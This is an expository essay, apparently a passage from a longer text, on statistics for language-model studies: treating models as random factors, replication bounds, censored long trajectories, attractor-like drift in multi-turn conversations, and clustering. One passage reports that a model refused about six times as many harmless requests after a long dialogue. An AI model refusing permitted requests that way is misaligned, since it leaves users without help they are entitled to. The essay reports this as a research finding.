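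Suppose a brain region responds more strongly to the nouns "chair", "house" and "tree" than to the verbs "run", "pay" and "speak". A researcher could report the result for those six words, or could report that the region responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) use this example in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* and note that most researchers would prefer the second version, since hardly anyone cares about the word "chair" in particular. But that version also covers thousands of words that no participant saw.

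A factor is anything that varies in a study, such as the word, the participant or the model. It is fixed if the conclusion is only about the particular words, people or models studied. It is random if these are a sample from a larger population and the researcher wants to generalise to the rest of it. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* applies this definition of a random factor to both people and test items. *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Clark, 1973) named the mistake of generalising to new words from a calculation that treats the words as fixed.

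Adding participants makes this mistake worse. If the three nouns happen to be unusually striking, everyone will respond strongly to them, and a larger group only makes the estimate for those three nouns more precise. Westfall and colleagues simulated studies in which stimuli of the same kind provoked moderately different responses. Treating the stimuli as random shrank the effect, measured in standard errors, by 17 percent with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67 percent with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. In the most extreme simulations in Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, false positives were at least ten times as common as they should have been. *A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination* (Mitterer, 2022) raised the same objection to a study that had emailed more than 250,000 people but used only ten names.

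### One model is one observation

With language models, runs take the place of participants, and models take the place of words. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, break down the score of run r, for prompt p on model m, as

Y = μ + αₘ + βₚ + (αβ)ₘₚ + ε

Here μ is the overall average, αₘ is the model's distance from it, and βₚ is the prompt's. The interaction (αβ)ₘₚ is whatever is peculiar to this combination of model and prompt, and ε is the variation from run to run. If a researcher averages over M models, N prompts and R runs of each combination, the variance of that average, as an estimate for all models and prompts, is

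Var = σ²_model / M + σ²_prompt / N + σ²_interaction / (MN) + σ²_run / (MNR)

With a single model, the first term equals σ²_model, and adding prompts or runs does not reduce it. The researcher also cannot estimate its size from that model's outputs, because they all contain the same αₘ and it takes at least two models to observe any difference between models.

Studies that compare models with people can easily overlook the difference between many runs of one model and many models. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) analyses judgements of "if" sentences, and its "respondents" are either human participants or single runs of a language model. The human results can generalise to other people, but a model's results only generalise to more runs of that model. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also studies "if" sentences but counts each model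 as one participant, which better suits a claim about models.

### How much models differ

Haase and colleagues measured all four sources of variance. They gave 12 models a standard creativity task, listing uses for a plastic bottle, and ran ten prompts 100 times each on every model. The prompts were a plain instruction, five strategies such as giving an example or assigning a creative persona, and four minor variations such as added typos. An automated scorer rated originality from 1 to 5, and fluency was measured as the number of ideas in an answer.

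| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeated sampling | 10.56% | 33.70% |

(The interaction share for fluency is the remainder after subtracting the other three.)

Putting the originality shares into the variance formula shows what the extra models contribute. If all 12,000 outputs had come from one model, the standard error for the average over new models and prompts would be 0.68 standard deviations. With 12 models and one run of each prompt per model, a total of 120 outputs, it would be 0.27, the same as in the actual experiment with 100 times as many outputs. The additional runs were useful for other purposes, such as measuring the sampling share. Haase and colleagues also recommend at least 50 runs for anyone interested in a model's rare, exceptional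 answers.

These percentages apply to one task about one object. Haase and colleagues also used each provider's default settings, so some of the 40.94 percent attributed to the model may come from differences in temperature or hidden instructions rather than in the models' weights.

Models differ much less on other tasks. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages shift a model's judgements, covered 12 models from five providers and attributed only 2.6 percent of the variance to differences between models. Its author still declines to extrapolate to untested model families. Even with a share this small, unlimited outputs from one model would be no more informative about the average model than one output from each of 38 models, since 1/0.026 is about 38.

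### A prompt effect found in one model

Researchers are often less interested in a model's average than in the effect of changing the prompt. If prompt A beats prompt B on one model, part of the difference comes from the prompts themselves and should appear in other models too. The rest comes from the interaction and belongs to this model. With enough runs to make the sampling noise negligible, the correlation between two models' prompt differences is

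σ²_prompt / (σ²_prompt + σ²_interaction)

This ratio is 36.43 / 48.50, or 0.75, for originality and 4.22 / 15.05, or 0.28, for fluency. If the effects follow a bell curve, a second model will put two prompts in the same order as the first about 77 percent of the time for originality and 59 percent for fluency, compared with 50 percent by chance. So a researcher who found, over thousands of runs, that a certain prompt gets more ideas out of one model would have learned very little about whether it does the same for another.

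The persona prompt, which told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, helped some models much more than others. It raised originality by 2.11 standard deviations over the model's own average for Gemma 3 27B, but by only 0.48 for Llama 3.3 70B. Grok 4.1 ranked first of the 12 models with this prompt but as low as eleventh with others, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second with every prompt. Researchers who tested only Llama could have concluded that persona prompts are nearly useless, or recommended them to everybody if they had tested only Gemma.

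The small model share in *AMEL* doesn't rule out such differences. The analysis used a random intercept for each model, which lets models differ in their average level but assumes that the earlier messages affect them all equally. Checking that assumption would require adding a random slope, which lets the size of the effect vary between models.

### When several models agree

A simple way to generalise is to repeat the study on more models. Suppose a share q of all models show an effect. If a researcher draws k models independently, all of them show it with probability qᵏ. This probability is below 5 percent for any q smaller than

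0.05^(1/k)

which is therefore the 95 percent lower limit on the share of models with the effect, given that all k showed it.

| Models tested, all with the effect | Lower limit on the share of models with it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 7 | 65% |
| 12 | 78% |
| 29 | 90% |

An effect found in the one model studied could still be absent from 95 percent of models. If five models are tested and all show it, that is just enough to conclude, at 95 percent confidence, that most models have it. When all k models tested show the effect and k is large, the rule of three gives a lower limit of about 1 − 3/k on the share of models that have it.

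The formula also requires solid evidence for the effect in each of the k models, and small changes in the same direction across models may not be enough. The study that introduced GSM-Symbolic, the benchmark of varied maths questions, reported that 25 models did consistently worse on the variants than on the original questions, and concluded that language models lack genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of them, treating the questions as a random factor, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. For five of those eight, the change was no longer significant under any of four alternative prompt formats. The original result therefore doesn't count as 25 replications, but eight out of twenty is not an estimate of how common the problem is either, because the other twelve models may have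 smaller drops that 100 original questions are too few to detect.

### Models are related to each other

The bound assumes independent draws from a population of models, but nobody can make such draws. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) points out that the models available for study exist because of particular commercial and research interests and don't represent the range of possible models.

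Language models have a lot in common, partly because developers train them on overlapping collections of web text. Many are variants of the same base model with some further training. Others are distilled, meaning that developers train them on the outputs of a stronger model, so the stronger model's habits can reappear in a model from a different company. When two related models agree, the second adds less evidence than an unrelated model would.

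In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested four versions of Gemma 3 and two Llama models. If all six had shown some effect, the formula would give a lower limit of 61 percent. If models from the same family always behaved alike, the six would amount to only two observations, and the limit would be 22 percent. The right limit is probably in between, because models from the same family can behave differently. Ranjan and colleagues found that when a task was split over several turns, one Gemma model got worse at copying words it had been given, with errors rising from 0 to 14.6 percent. Another Gemma model, which differed only in having extra training for use at lower numerical precision, got better.

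Testing only related models narrows the population a result applies to more than it invalidates the result. If every tested model has some habit because they were all trained on similar web text, the next model trained on similar text will probably have it too. The evidence that a model trained on different data will have it is much weaker.

### What six models can show about the rest

Ranjan and colleagues tested whether six models can tell their own words from a user's. Each model received pairs of words, some with the second word missing. It repeated the second word if it was given and made one up if it was not, rated how related the two words were, and then judged where the second word had come from. The main analysis treated the six models as fixed. As a check, they repeated part of it with the model as a random factor, which gave estimates of how much of the variance lies between models.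 They call these estimates "indicative rather than precise".

A rough calculation shows how imprecise these variance estimates are. For k independent models whose values follow a bell curve, the estimated variance divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by k − 1. With six models, the true variance between models could be anywhere from 0.39 to 6.0 times the estimate. The table applies this range to the published figures and leaves the rest of the variance unchanged.

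| Outcome | Estimated share between models | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to repeat a given word | 36% | 18–77% |
| Judging correctly where a word came from | 49% | 27–85% |
| Rating how related two words are | 4% | 2–22% |

These ranges are still too narrow, because they count four versions of Gemma 3 as independent models. For the first outcome, the data are compatible with either the models being fairly similar or differences between them accounting for nearly all of the variation. More trials would not help, as each of the first two rows is already based on 1,728.

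The creativity experiment has the same problem to a lesser degree. Haase and colleagues give a confidence interval of 40.25 to 41.60 percent for the model share of originality, but they calculated it by resampling runs within each combination of model and prompt. The interval therefore shows how much the share would vary if someone reran the same 12 models on the same ten prompts. For a new set of 12 models, the rough calculation gives about 26 to 67 percent.

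A very small p-value can be just as misleading. Ranjan and colleagues report that splitting the task over several turns reduced copying errors, with p below 0.001. The result held when they treated the model as a random factor, but that analysis also used only random intercepts. Errors fell in five of the six models and rose in the sixth. Extending the replication bound to allow one exception gives a lower limit of 42 percent for the share of models that show the effect, so it might not occur in most models. Ranjan and colleagues restrict these conclusions to the six models they tested.

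Explaining why models differ takes even more models. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) relates brain data to the differences between three languages, and notes that three languages leave about one degree of freedom however many people take part. Anyone who compares three models of different sizes and attributes the result to size has the same problem. Fitting a straight line uses two degrees of freedom, one for the slope and one for the intercept, so three points leave only one to test the fit.

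### Which other models?

A finding about one model can hold for some other models and fail for others. The models most similar to it are its own checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training. Next come models that differ only in the training seed, the number that determines the random starting weights and other random choices in training. Then come other sizes of the same design, other families, and finally later versions, which may differ in all of these ways at once.

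Trott tested whether some attention heads attend mostly to the previous token across checkpoints, seeds and model sizes, as an earlier finding suggested. Attention heads are the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Trott measured each head's attention to the previous token as the average of A(i, i − 1) over a sentence, where A(i, j) is the share of attention that token i gives to token j. The models came from Pythia, a family whose developers released many checkpoints for research. Trott used nine seeds in each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and 16 checkpoints of each.

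In all of these models, the heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise at about the same time will correlate strongly, so the shared timing is more informative than the exact figures. In larger models the heads appeared slightly earlier and became more specialised. Their location was much less consistent, and in the smallest models the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

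*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found a similar split in how Pythia models use context to settle the meaning of ambiguous words. This ability developed in much the same way in every seed of the smallest model, but the layer with the most important attention heads varied. A researcher with only one seed could have reported both the ability and the layer as facts about the model's design, and would have been wrong about the layer.

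Trott therefore recommends stating what should carry over. Two models might have components that do the same job, develop at the same time, sit at the same depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space. Trott's results support similarity in when components develop, and give only limited support to similarity in depth. The study didn't test whether the heads do the same job, because it measured where they attend and not how they affect the output. All 36 trained models in the study belong to one family and learned from the same data, so it has a sample of one for generalising to other families.

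Findings are hardest to extend to later versions of a model, since those don't exist yet when the study appears. Providers also update models without announcing it, so the same name may refer to a different model a month later. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to limit their claims to the model, version and date they tested. Even close variants can differ a lot. In the creativity experiment, the version of Qwen 3 235B that reasons before answering averaged 30.1 ideas, while the ordinary version averaged 48.3.

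### When one model is enough

Many good questions can be answered without studying a population of models. One model is enough to show that a language model can do something, or to refute a general rule by being an exception to it. In the experiment by Ranjan and colleagues, the largest model, Llama 4, did about as well as smaller ones on several measures, which is enough to reject the idea that larger models are always better at this task.

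Someone deciding whether to use a particular model should study that model. Lin treats results as specific to one model by default and cites a comparison on 11 text-classification tasks in which no model family was consistently best. A company that wants to sort its customers' complaints with one model would therefore learn more from testing it on a few hundred of those complaints than from a survey of thirty other models. The model is a fixed factor in this case, so σ²_model drops out of the calculation.

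Tracing how one network produces an output can take months. Trott accepts that researchers who only want to understand that network need not worry about whether their findings generalise. Some models have so many users that understanding them is worthwhile even if the findings apply to no other model. But Trott doubts that most interpretability research aims only to understand one network, since it tends to look for mechanisms that many models share.

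A study of one model can also give other researchers something precise to look for. Trott considers the induction head the most promising candidate for a general mechanism. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps to predict that the token that came next then will come next again. This definition doesn't depend on any particular model, and researchers have since found induction heads in models of various sizes, at similar stages of training and at similar relative depths.

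## What short trajectories leave out

A study that covers many prompts, runs and models can still stop every output at the same horizon, the maximum number of tokens or turns for which a researcher observes a trajectory. Statisticians call the resulting loss of information censoring. When a behaviour does not appear before the horizon, the researcher cannot tell whether it would have begun later. A researcher who counts it as absent in all these cases will underestimate how often it occurs in longer use.

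### How the horizon changes a rate

Suppose that a behaviour has the same chance h of starting at every turn of a conversation, as long as it hasn't started already. Statisticians call h the hazard. A conversation gets through L turns without the behaviour with probability (1 − h)ᴸ, so the share of conversations that show it by turn L is

1 − (1 − h)ᴸ

With h = 0.02, 18 percent of conversations show the behaviour by turn 10, 64 percent by turn 50 and 87 percent by turn 100. A tester who stopped at turn 10 and another who stopped at turn 50 would report very different rates for the same model, and both would be right for the length they tested.

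The absence of a behaviour in short conversations is also weak evidence that it will be rare in longer ones. If it never appears in twenty conversations of ten turns, or 200 turns in total, the rule of three implies that the hazard could still be as high as about 1.5 percent per turn. At that hazard, 53 percent of 50-turn conversations would show the behaviour.

Even this calculation assumes that the hazard stays constant. In the next table, the hazard is 2 percent in every row for the first ten turns, but differs between rows after that.

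| Hazard after turn 10 | Share by turn 10 | Share by turn 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0 | 18% | 18% |
| Stays at 2% | 18% | 64% |
| Rises to 10% | 18% | 99% |

More ten-turn conversations would make the 18 percent estimate more precise, but we could not use them to distinguish between the three rows, however many we collected. For example, an agent that goes wrong only after its original instructions have dropped out of its memory has a hazard near zero until then.

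### Trajectories that end early

Conversations often have different lengths, because some finish by themselves or run into a technical error. A survival curve makes use of all of them. It shows the share of trajectories in which the behaviour has not yet started by turn t, and the usual way to calculate it is the Kaplan-Meier estimate:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

Here dⱼ is the number of trajectories in which the behaviour starts at turn j, and nⱼ is the number that reach turn j without having shown it earlier. A trajectory that ends at turn 5 without showing the behaviour counts towards nⱼ for the first five turns only.

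Suppose a researcher starts twenty conversations. The behaviour begins in two at turn 3, eight others end normally after turn 5, and the behaviour begins in two of the remaining ten at turn 8. The survival curve falls to 18/20 = 0.9 at turn 3 and to 0.9 × 8/10 = 0.72 at turn 8, so the estimated share with the behaviour is 28 percent. Counting the eight short conversations as free of it would give 4/20, or 20 percent, and leaving them out would give 4/12, or 33 percent.

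The estimate assumes that conversations that ended early had the same risk as those that continued. This may be false for language models. If a model tends to end conversations when they become strange, the ones that end early are the most likely to have gone wrong.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied survival curves to a version of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on delayed rewards. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait, or take one marshmallow and end the episode. Agents that waited all 20 steps received two. The researchers ran 84,540 trajectories with eight models, varying the agents' personas, whether they could see what other agents did, and whether they had to question themselves before acting.

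On average, 6.2 percent of agents took the marshmallow at the first step. If the same share of the remaining agents had taken it at each later step, 72 percent would have taken it by step 20, but only 17.6 percent did. After the first step, the share averaged about 0.7 percent per step.

Part of this fall may come from pooling agents that differ in patience. The odds of taking the marshmallow at a given step were 8.65 times as high for agents with a child's persona as for those with an adult's. Impatient agents take the marshmallow early, so those still waiting are more patient on average, and the overall hazard falls even if no individual agent's hazard changes.

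The shape of the curve also differed between models. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini had a nearly flat hazard, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early and a late period of failures, so extrapolating from the steps in between, where failures were rarer, would have predicted too few failures.

A short horizon can distort a typology as well as a rate. Bogdanov and colleagues sorted the reasons that agents gave just before taking the marshmallow. In roughly the first six steps, 42.6 percent of the reasons were about impulse or craving. In the last six, that share was 16.0 percent, while 19.7 percent were about fatigue and 42.4 percent weighed costs against benefits. Someone who had stopped after a few steps would have seen fatigue as a minor category. (The researchers don't think that the models got tired. They suggest that the models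 reproduce the way people write about waiting, or that the task makes different excuses plausible at different times.)

### Where long conversations end up

Some differences between models appear only after several turns. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had two copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They embedded every response and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the remaining differences depended more on the model than on the topic. The debates started in a shared region of the embedding space and moved towards different regions for different models. They started close together partly because every debate on a topic opened with the same neutral statement.

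Ko and Geiping scored eight models on how separate each one's final responses were from those of the others. They divided the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints around their centre. They took scores above 1 as a sign of separation, and the scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

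But this score can't be below 1. Let W be the average squared distance of a model's own endpoints from their centre, and D the average squared distance of the other model's endpoints from that same centre. The average squared distance between the two sets is D + W, so the score is

(D + W) / W = 1 + D/W

Two models with identical distributions of endpoints would score about 2. Four of the eight models scored less than that, so for each of these, the nearest other model's endpoints were closer to its centre than its own endpoints were. A low score is no evidence that two models are separate, but it doesn't prove that they overlap completely, since a compact group can sit near the middle of a wide one.

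The silhouette is more informative here. It runs from −1 to 1, and is positive when items are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. Grouping the endpoints by model gave 0.066, and grouping them by topic gave −0.032. The grouping by model is very unlikely to have arisen by chance, but it is weak.

Ko and Geiping also repeated some of the debates with three random seeds and ran others in which neither side had to argue for a position. Both sets of runs reached similar regions. So there is decent evidence that models drift in characteristic directions, but much less evidence that each one reaches a distinct destination. Across topics, final responses were less spread out than those at the start for three models and more spread out for the other five. One of those five, Claude Opus, had only ten turns because of its cost.

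In mathematics, an attractor is a state or region that a system approaches from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances. The endpoint of a 20-turn debate is where the researchers stopped it, so it may not be an attractor in this sense. Ko and Geiping reasonably call the regions "attractor-like". The endpoints also depend on the debate partner. When two different models debated each other, their final responses were on average 23.6 percent closer together than when each debated itself.

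The best-known case of conversations settling into a pattern is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing. As Ko and Geiping summarise it, more than 90 percent of conversations between copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and then to symbols and very few words. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. A sample of only the opening turns would have contained little besides philosophy.

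Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in seven newer or smaller models. Each model had five 60-message dialogues with a copy of itself, starting from "Hello!" and a prompt that gave both copies complete freedom. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash reached the spiritual or symbolic phases within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

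This makes it unlikely that the pattern is limited to one company's models. It does not show that users will encounter the pattern, because conversations between two copies of a model with no task are very unusual. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the phases and was also one of the models under study.

### Late switching

A trajectory switches late if it is in one cluster at a short horizon and in another at a longer one. Late switching can make a conclusion depend on which step the researcher stops at.

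In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed a model's output back to it as input for 30 steps, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, and inserted text partway through to see whether this moved the run to a different cluster. In the main setting, where each output was added to a growing transcript, up to about 67 percent of runs ended in a different cluster from a matching run without the insertion. But two runs of the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35 percent of the time even when nothing was inserted, so roughly half of the apparent effect was randomness.

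Kaplanski then counted the runs that were still in their new cluster at the last step. When the model could see the whole transcript, 51 percent stayed after an insertion of 1,500 tokens, 32 percent after 2,000 and 41 percent after 3,000. The apparent drop in durability with larger insertions shrank from 14.3 percentage points to 3.9 when Kaplanski ran the loops for another 50 steps, and the 95 percent interval for the longer runs included zero. About half of the original drop came from taking the first measurement while the inserted text still dominated the transcript.

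The results also depend on how much earlier text the loop keeps. When it kept only the last 12,000 characters, the inserted text had usually disappeared by the final step, and only about 16 percent of runs stayed in their new cluster. A result from 30 steps with full memory therefore doesn't apply to a product that regularly discards old messages.

Early turns do contain some information about later ones. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds, with three runs for each of five models. They embedded the text in blocks of ten rounds and measured how far each block was from the first. This distance rose quickly and then levelled off, with an average of 0.192 between the first ten rounds and the last 500. (The measure is cosine distance, which is 0 for embeddings that point in the same direction.)

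A curve fitted to the first 50 rounds predicted each model's eventual level with an average error of 0.060, which is useful but almost a third of the average distance. Other features changed much later. Vocabulary growth, for example, stayed close to a reference curve for about 500 rounds before clearly departing from it. Most of Kong and colleagues' tests of ways to make the conversations more diverse lasted 200 rounds, too short to show a change that late.

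### What a whole-trajectory average hides

A longer horizon doesn't help if the analysis then averages over the whole trajectory. Suppose 10 percent of the sentences in the first 40 turns of a conversation are about spirituality, and 90 percent in the last 10 turns. If all turns are equally long, the average is 26 percent, the same as for a very different conversation that stayed at 26 percent throughout. Averaging the embeddings of all the turns would cause the same problem, because it would place the first conversation somewhere between its two phases.

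Okcu and colleagues clustered a model's hidden states as it navigated a small grid, and observed this kind of change within single decisions. The mix of clusters changed substantially after the model settled on a move. Clusters that tended to contain sentences about solving and answering became more common, and clusters that had more to do with reading and reconstructing the grid became rarer. A single average per decision would have combined the two stages.

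The variance of a whole trajectory can be just as misleading. In *Semantic Lenia*, Kayama (2026) steered models towards a concept such as computers by adjusting the scores of all tokens at every step. When the adjustment was constant, Llama 3.1 8B was repeating "Data Data" within about 50 steps. Kayama tried to detect such loops automatically by checking whether the variance of the tokens' perplexity was below 10. A token's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability, so it stays low and steady in a repetitive loop.

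Some runs became repetitive only partway through, and the first token of the loop was often extremely unlikely, with a perplexity of around 100,000. In a run of 150 tokens, one such token is enough to raise the variance in perplexity to about 66 million, so a run that ended in a loop could look extremely varied. Kayama therefore measured the variance in a rolling window, after discarding the initial phase and the spike.

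Kayama's better steering method weakened or reversed the push when the text got too close to the concept. With Llama 3.1 70B, it avoided loops up to the 150-token limit. Preliminary runs of up to 800 tokens lasted for hundreds of steps but gradually became repetitive, so the description of these texts as stable was true only up to the original limit. All the main runs used a single random seed, so it is unclear how typical the timing is.

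### Behaviour that forced continuation creates

A researcher can get longer trajectories by blocking the model's end-of-text token or telling the model to keep going, but this creates the opposite error. If the model would normally have stopped after 200 tokens, the next 800 show what it does when it can't stop, a situation that may never arise in ordinary use.

In *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Models*, Horváth (2026) blocked the end-of-text token in nine small models and generated 1,000 tokens from each of 1,000 prompts. Horváth recorded a hidden state every ten tokens, scaled these vectors to length 1, and measured the distance between trajectories from different prompts. The distances fell at first, then fluctuated around a plateau. For Qwen2.5-3B at temperature 0.5, the plateau was about 0.75, compared with 1.41 for vectors at right angles.

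Horváth summarised each curve with the equation

dₜ₊₁ ≈ λdₜ + ε

where dₜ is the average distance at step t. If λ is between 0 and 1, the distance approaches ε / (1 − λ). This looks like a way to measure how quickly trajectories converge. But most of the 1,000 tokens belong to the plateau, so the fitted λ mainly reflects the small fluctuations there and not the speed of the initial fall. Horváth points this out, and also warns that similar hidden states do not imply similar texts. The study did not measure repetition in the texts themselves. Some of the fall in distance may also come from text that the models would never have written if they had been free to stop.

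Fixed-length conversations have a milder version of this problem. After two models have said goodbye, they must keep replying until they reach the limit, and their messages become short and repetitive. This resembles the final phase of "spiritual bliss", whose criteria in the classification were compressed prose and repeated tokens. To avoid counting ordinary farewells as spiritual bliss, Lopez-Sola and colleagues accepted the final phase only if the conversation had spent some time in the later phases before the repetition began.

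Forcing a model to continue can be sensible when making training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes generating very long research conversations for this purpose, using a model that tended to answer after a handful of searches. While a conversation was below 60 percent of its target length, the software removed the types of message that invite a conclusion, and it asked the model to continue when it stalled. The resulting conversations would be a poor sample of how long the model searches by itself.

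Researchers who need trajectories of equal length can still record where each model would have stopped, and report the text before and after that point separately.

### Claims that short outputs support

Censoring affects only trajectories that the researcher cut off. If a model answers "Canberra" and ends its text, the trajectory is complete. Reporting how many outputs reached the limit is therefore useful. If 18 percent of outputs show a behaviour and another 5 percent reached the limit without showing it, the rate without a limit is between 18 and 23 percent. If every output without the behaviour reached the limit, the upper end is 100 percent.

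One-token outputs are enough to test a claim about the first token. When that token is the answer to a multiple-choice question, researchers with access to the model's probabilities can read off the exact chance of each option without sampling. Early tokens can also matter for what follows. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) reports that correct and made-up answers diverge at the first step, but in an example from *ARBITER* (2026), the hidden states of 24 outputs formed one tight group at the early tokens and separated only later.

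A model's short answer can also differ from the answer it would give after reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tested this by making models answer before reasoning and again at each step. In about half of the multiple-choice examples, the answer changed at least once, so the immediate answer was not a safe substitute for the final one.

Similarly, a test on the first turn is good evidence about first turns. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models harmful requests both with no earlier conversation and after one of the 60-message dialogues. The share of safe responses was higher after a dialogue in all five models that had room to improve, by a lot for three and hardly at all for GPT-4.1 nano. Grok 4.3 also refused about six times as many harmless requests after a dialogue as it did without one. Other kinds of long conversation could have different effects,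 and a first-turn test would miss all of these effects.

Researchers with a limited budget can run both short and long conversations. If the hazard is constant, many short conversations are as informative about it as a few long ones with the same total number of turns, but only the long ones can reveal that it changes. If a late behaviour occurs in at least 26 percent of long conversations, a sample of ten has at least a 95 percent chance of including it. Researchers need more long conversations to have the same chance of finding a rarer late behaviour, and extra short ones don't help.

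## How trajectories are turned into clusters, and why methods disagree on their number

Before software can sort trajectories into clusters, researchers have to decide what to compare, how to turn it into numbers and what counts as similar. Depending on these decisions, the same set of outputs can produce two clusters or forty.

### Turning trajectories into points

Most clustering methods group points, each of which is a list of numbers. A point can represent a whole answer, as in Farquhar and colleagues' work on wrong answers, or one sentence of reasoning, as in Okcu and colleagues' study of a model navigating a grid. It can also represent many trajectories. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 64,380 attempts by AI agents to solve software problems. Each agent combined a language model with a framework, the software that gives the model its tools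 and workflow. Each of the 126 agents became one point summarising hundreds of trajectories.

Summarising an agent's many runs as one point makes the point more stable but hides how the runs vary. If half of an agent's runs took 10 turns and the other half took 60, the median would be 35 turns, though no run took that long. Clusters of agents therefore can't show whether a single agent behaves in several distinct ways.

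Ma and colleagues described each agent by 16 features, such as its error rate and the share of its actions that ran tests. Researchers who don't know in advance which features matter often use embeddings or hidden states instead, but this makes it harder to tell why two points are close together. Two answers may have similar embeddings because they express the same idea, or only because they share a topic, length and tone.

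Trajectories also differ in length, but each must become a point with the same number of coordinates. Averaging over the whole trajectory solves this but discards the order of events. Ma and colleagues kept some of the order by using relative positions, such as the share of an agent's exploration that took place in the first quarter of its turns. That quarter is 11 turns in a 44-turn run but only two or three in a 10-turn run.

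*Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) compares series of numbers directly, using dynamic time warping. This method matches every value in one series to at least one value in the other, keeping both in order, and looks for the matching with the smallest total difference. For example, the distance between the series (1, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 3, 1) is zero, because the 3 in the first can match both 3s in the second. This is useful if the same pattern can unfold quickly or slowly, but not if the researcher cares about the speed.

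For embeddings, the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. If all vectors have length 1, it contains the same information as the straight-line distance:

‖x − y‖² = 2 × (1 − cosine similarity)

Scale matters more when features have different units, because those with the largest numbers would otherwise dominate the distances. Ma and colleagues standardised their features by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

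Many researchers then reduce the number of dimensions, often with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Keeping only the first few directions makes the data easier to plot and cluster, but discards any differences along the others. Ma and colleagues reduced their data from 16 dimensions to three.

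### k-means and the silhouette

The most common grouping method is k-means. The researcher chooses a number of groups k, and the method looks for the grouping that minimises

Σₖ Σ_{i in group k} ‖xᵢ − μₖ‖²

where μₖ is the average of the points in group k. This sum is called the inertia. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Different starting centres can lead to different results, so the software usually tries several and keeps the best.

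The inertia can't determine k by itself, because more groups always allow a lower value. The silhouette takes the distance between groups into account as well. For each item i it is

sᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ) / max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

where aᵢ is the average distance to the other items in the same group and bᵢ is the average distance to the items in the nearest other group. An item alone in its group scores 0 by convention.

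If four outputs have lengths of 1, 2, 8 and 9 sentences and are split into two groups, {1, 2} and {8, 9}, the first output has a = 1 and b = (7 + 8)/2 = 7.5, so its silhouette is 6.5/7.5 = 0.87. The table shows the best grouping for each k.

| k | Groups | Inertia | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 8, 9} | 50 | not defined |
| 2 | {1, 2}, {8, 9} | 1 | 0.86 |
| 3 | {1}, {2}, {8, 9} | 0.5 | 0.42 |
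| 4 | {1}, {2}, {8}, {9} | 0 | 0 |

The silhouette is highest for two groups. The inertia falls steeply up to k = 2 and hardly at all after that. Researchers call such a bend an elbow and often choose the k where it occurs.

K-means returns k groups whether or not the data contain any. Given the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and k = 2, it splits them between 50 and 51, although the gap there is no larger than anywhere else. This split has an average silhouette of 0.62, which looks respectable. With k = 5, k-means returns five groups of about twenty. The silhouette that data without real groups can reach depends on their shape and number of dimensions, so no fixed score separates real clusters from arbitrary ones. The silhouette also can't show that the data form a single group, because with k = 1 there is no other group to compare with.

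### What other methods count as a cluster

In k-means, a cluster is a set of points that share a nearest centre. This works well for compact groups of similar size but tends to split long or curved ones. Other methods define clusters differently, so two methods can give different numbers of clusters for the same data without either being wrong.

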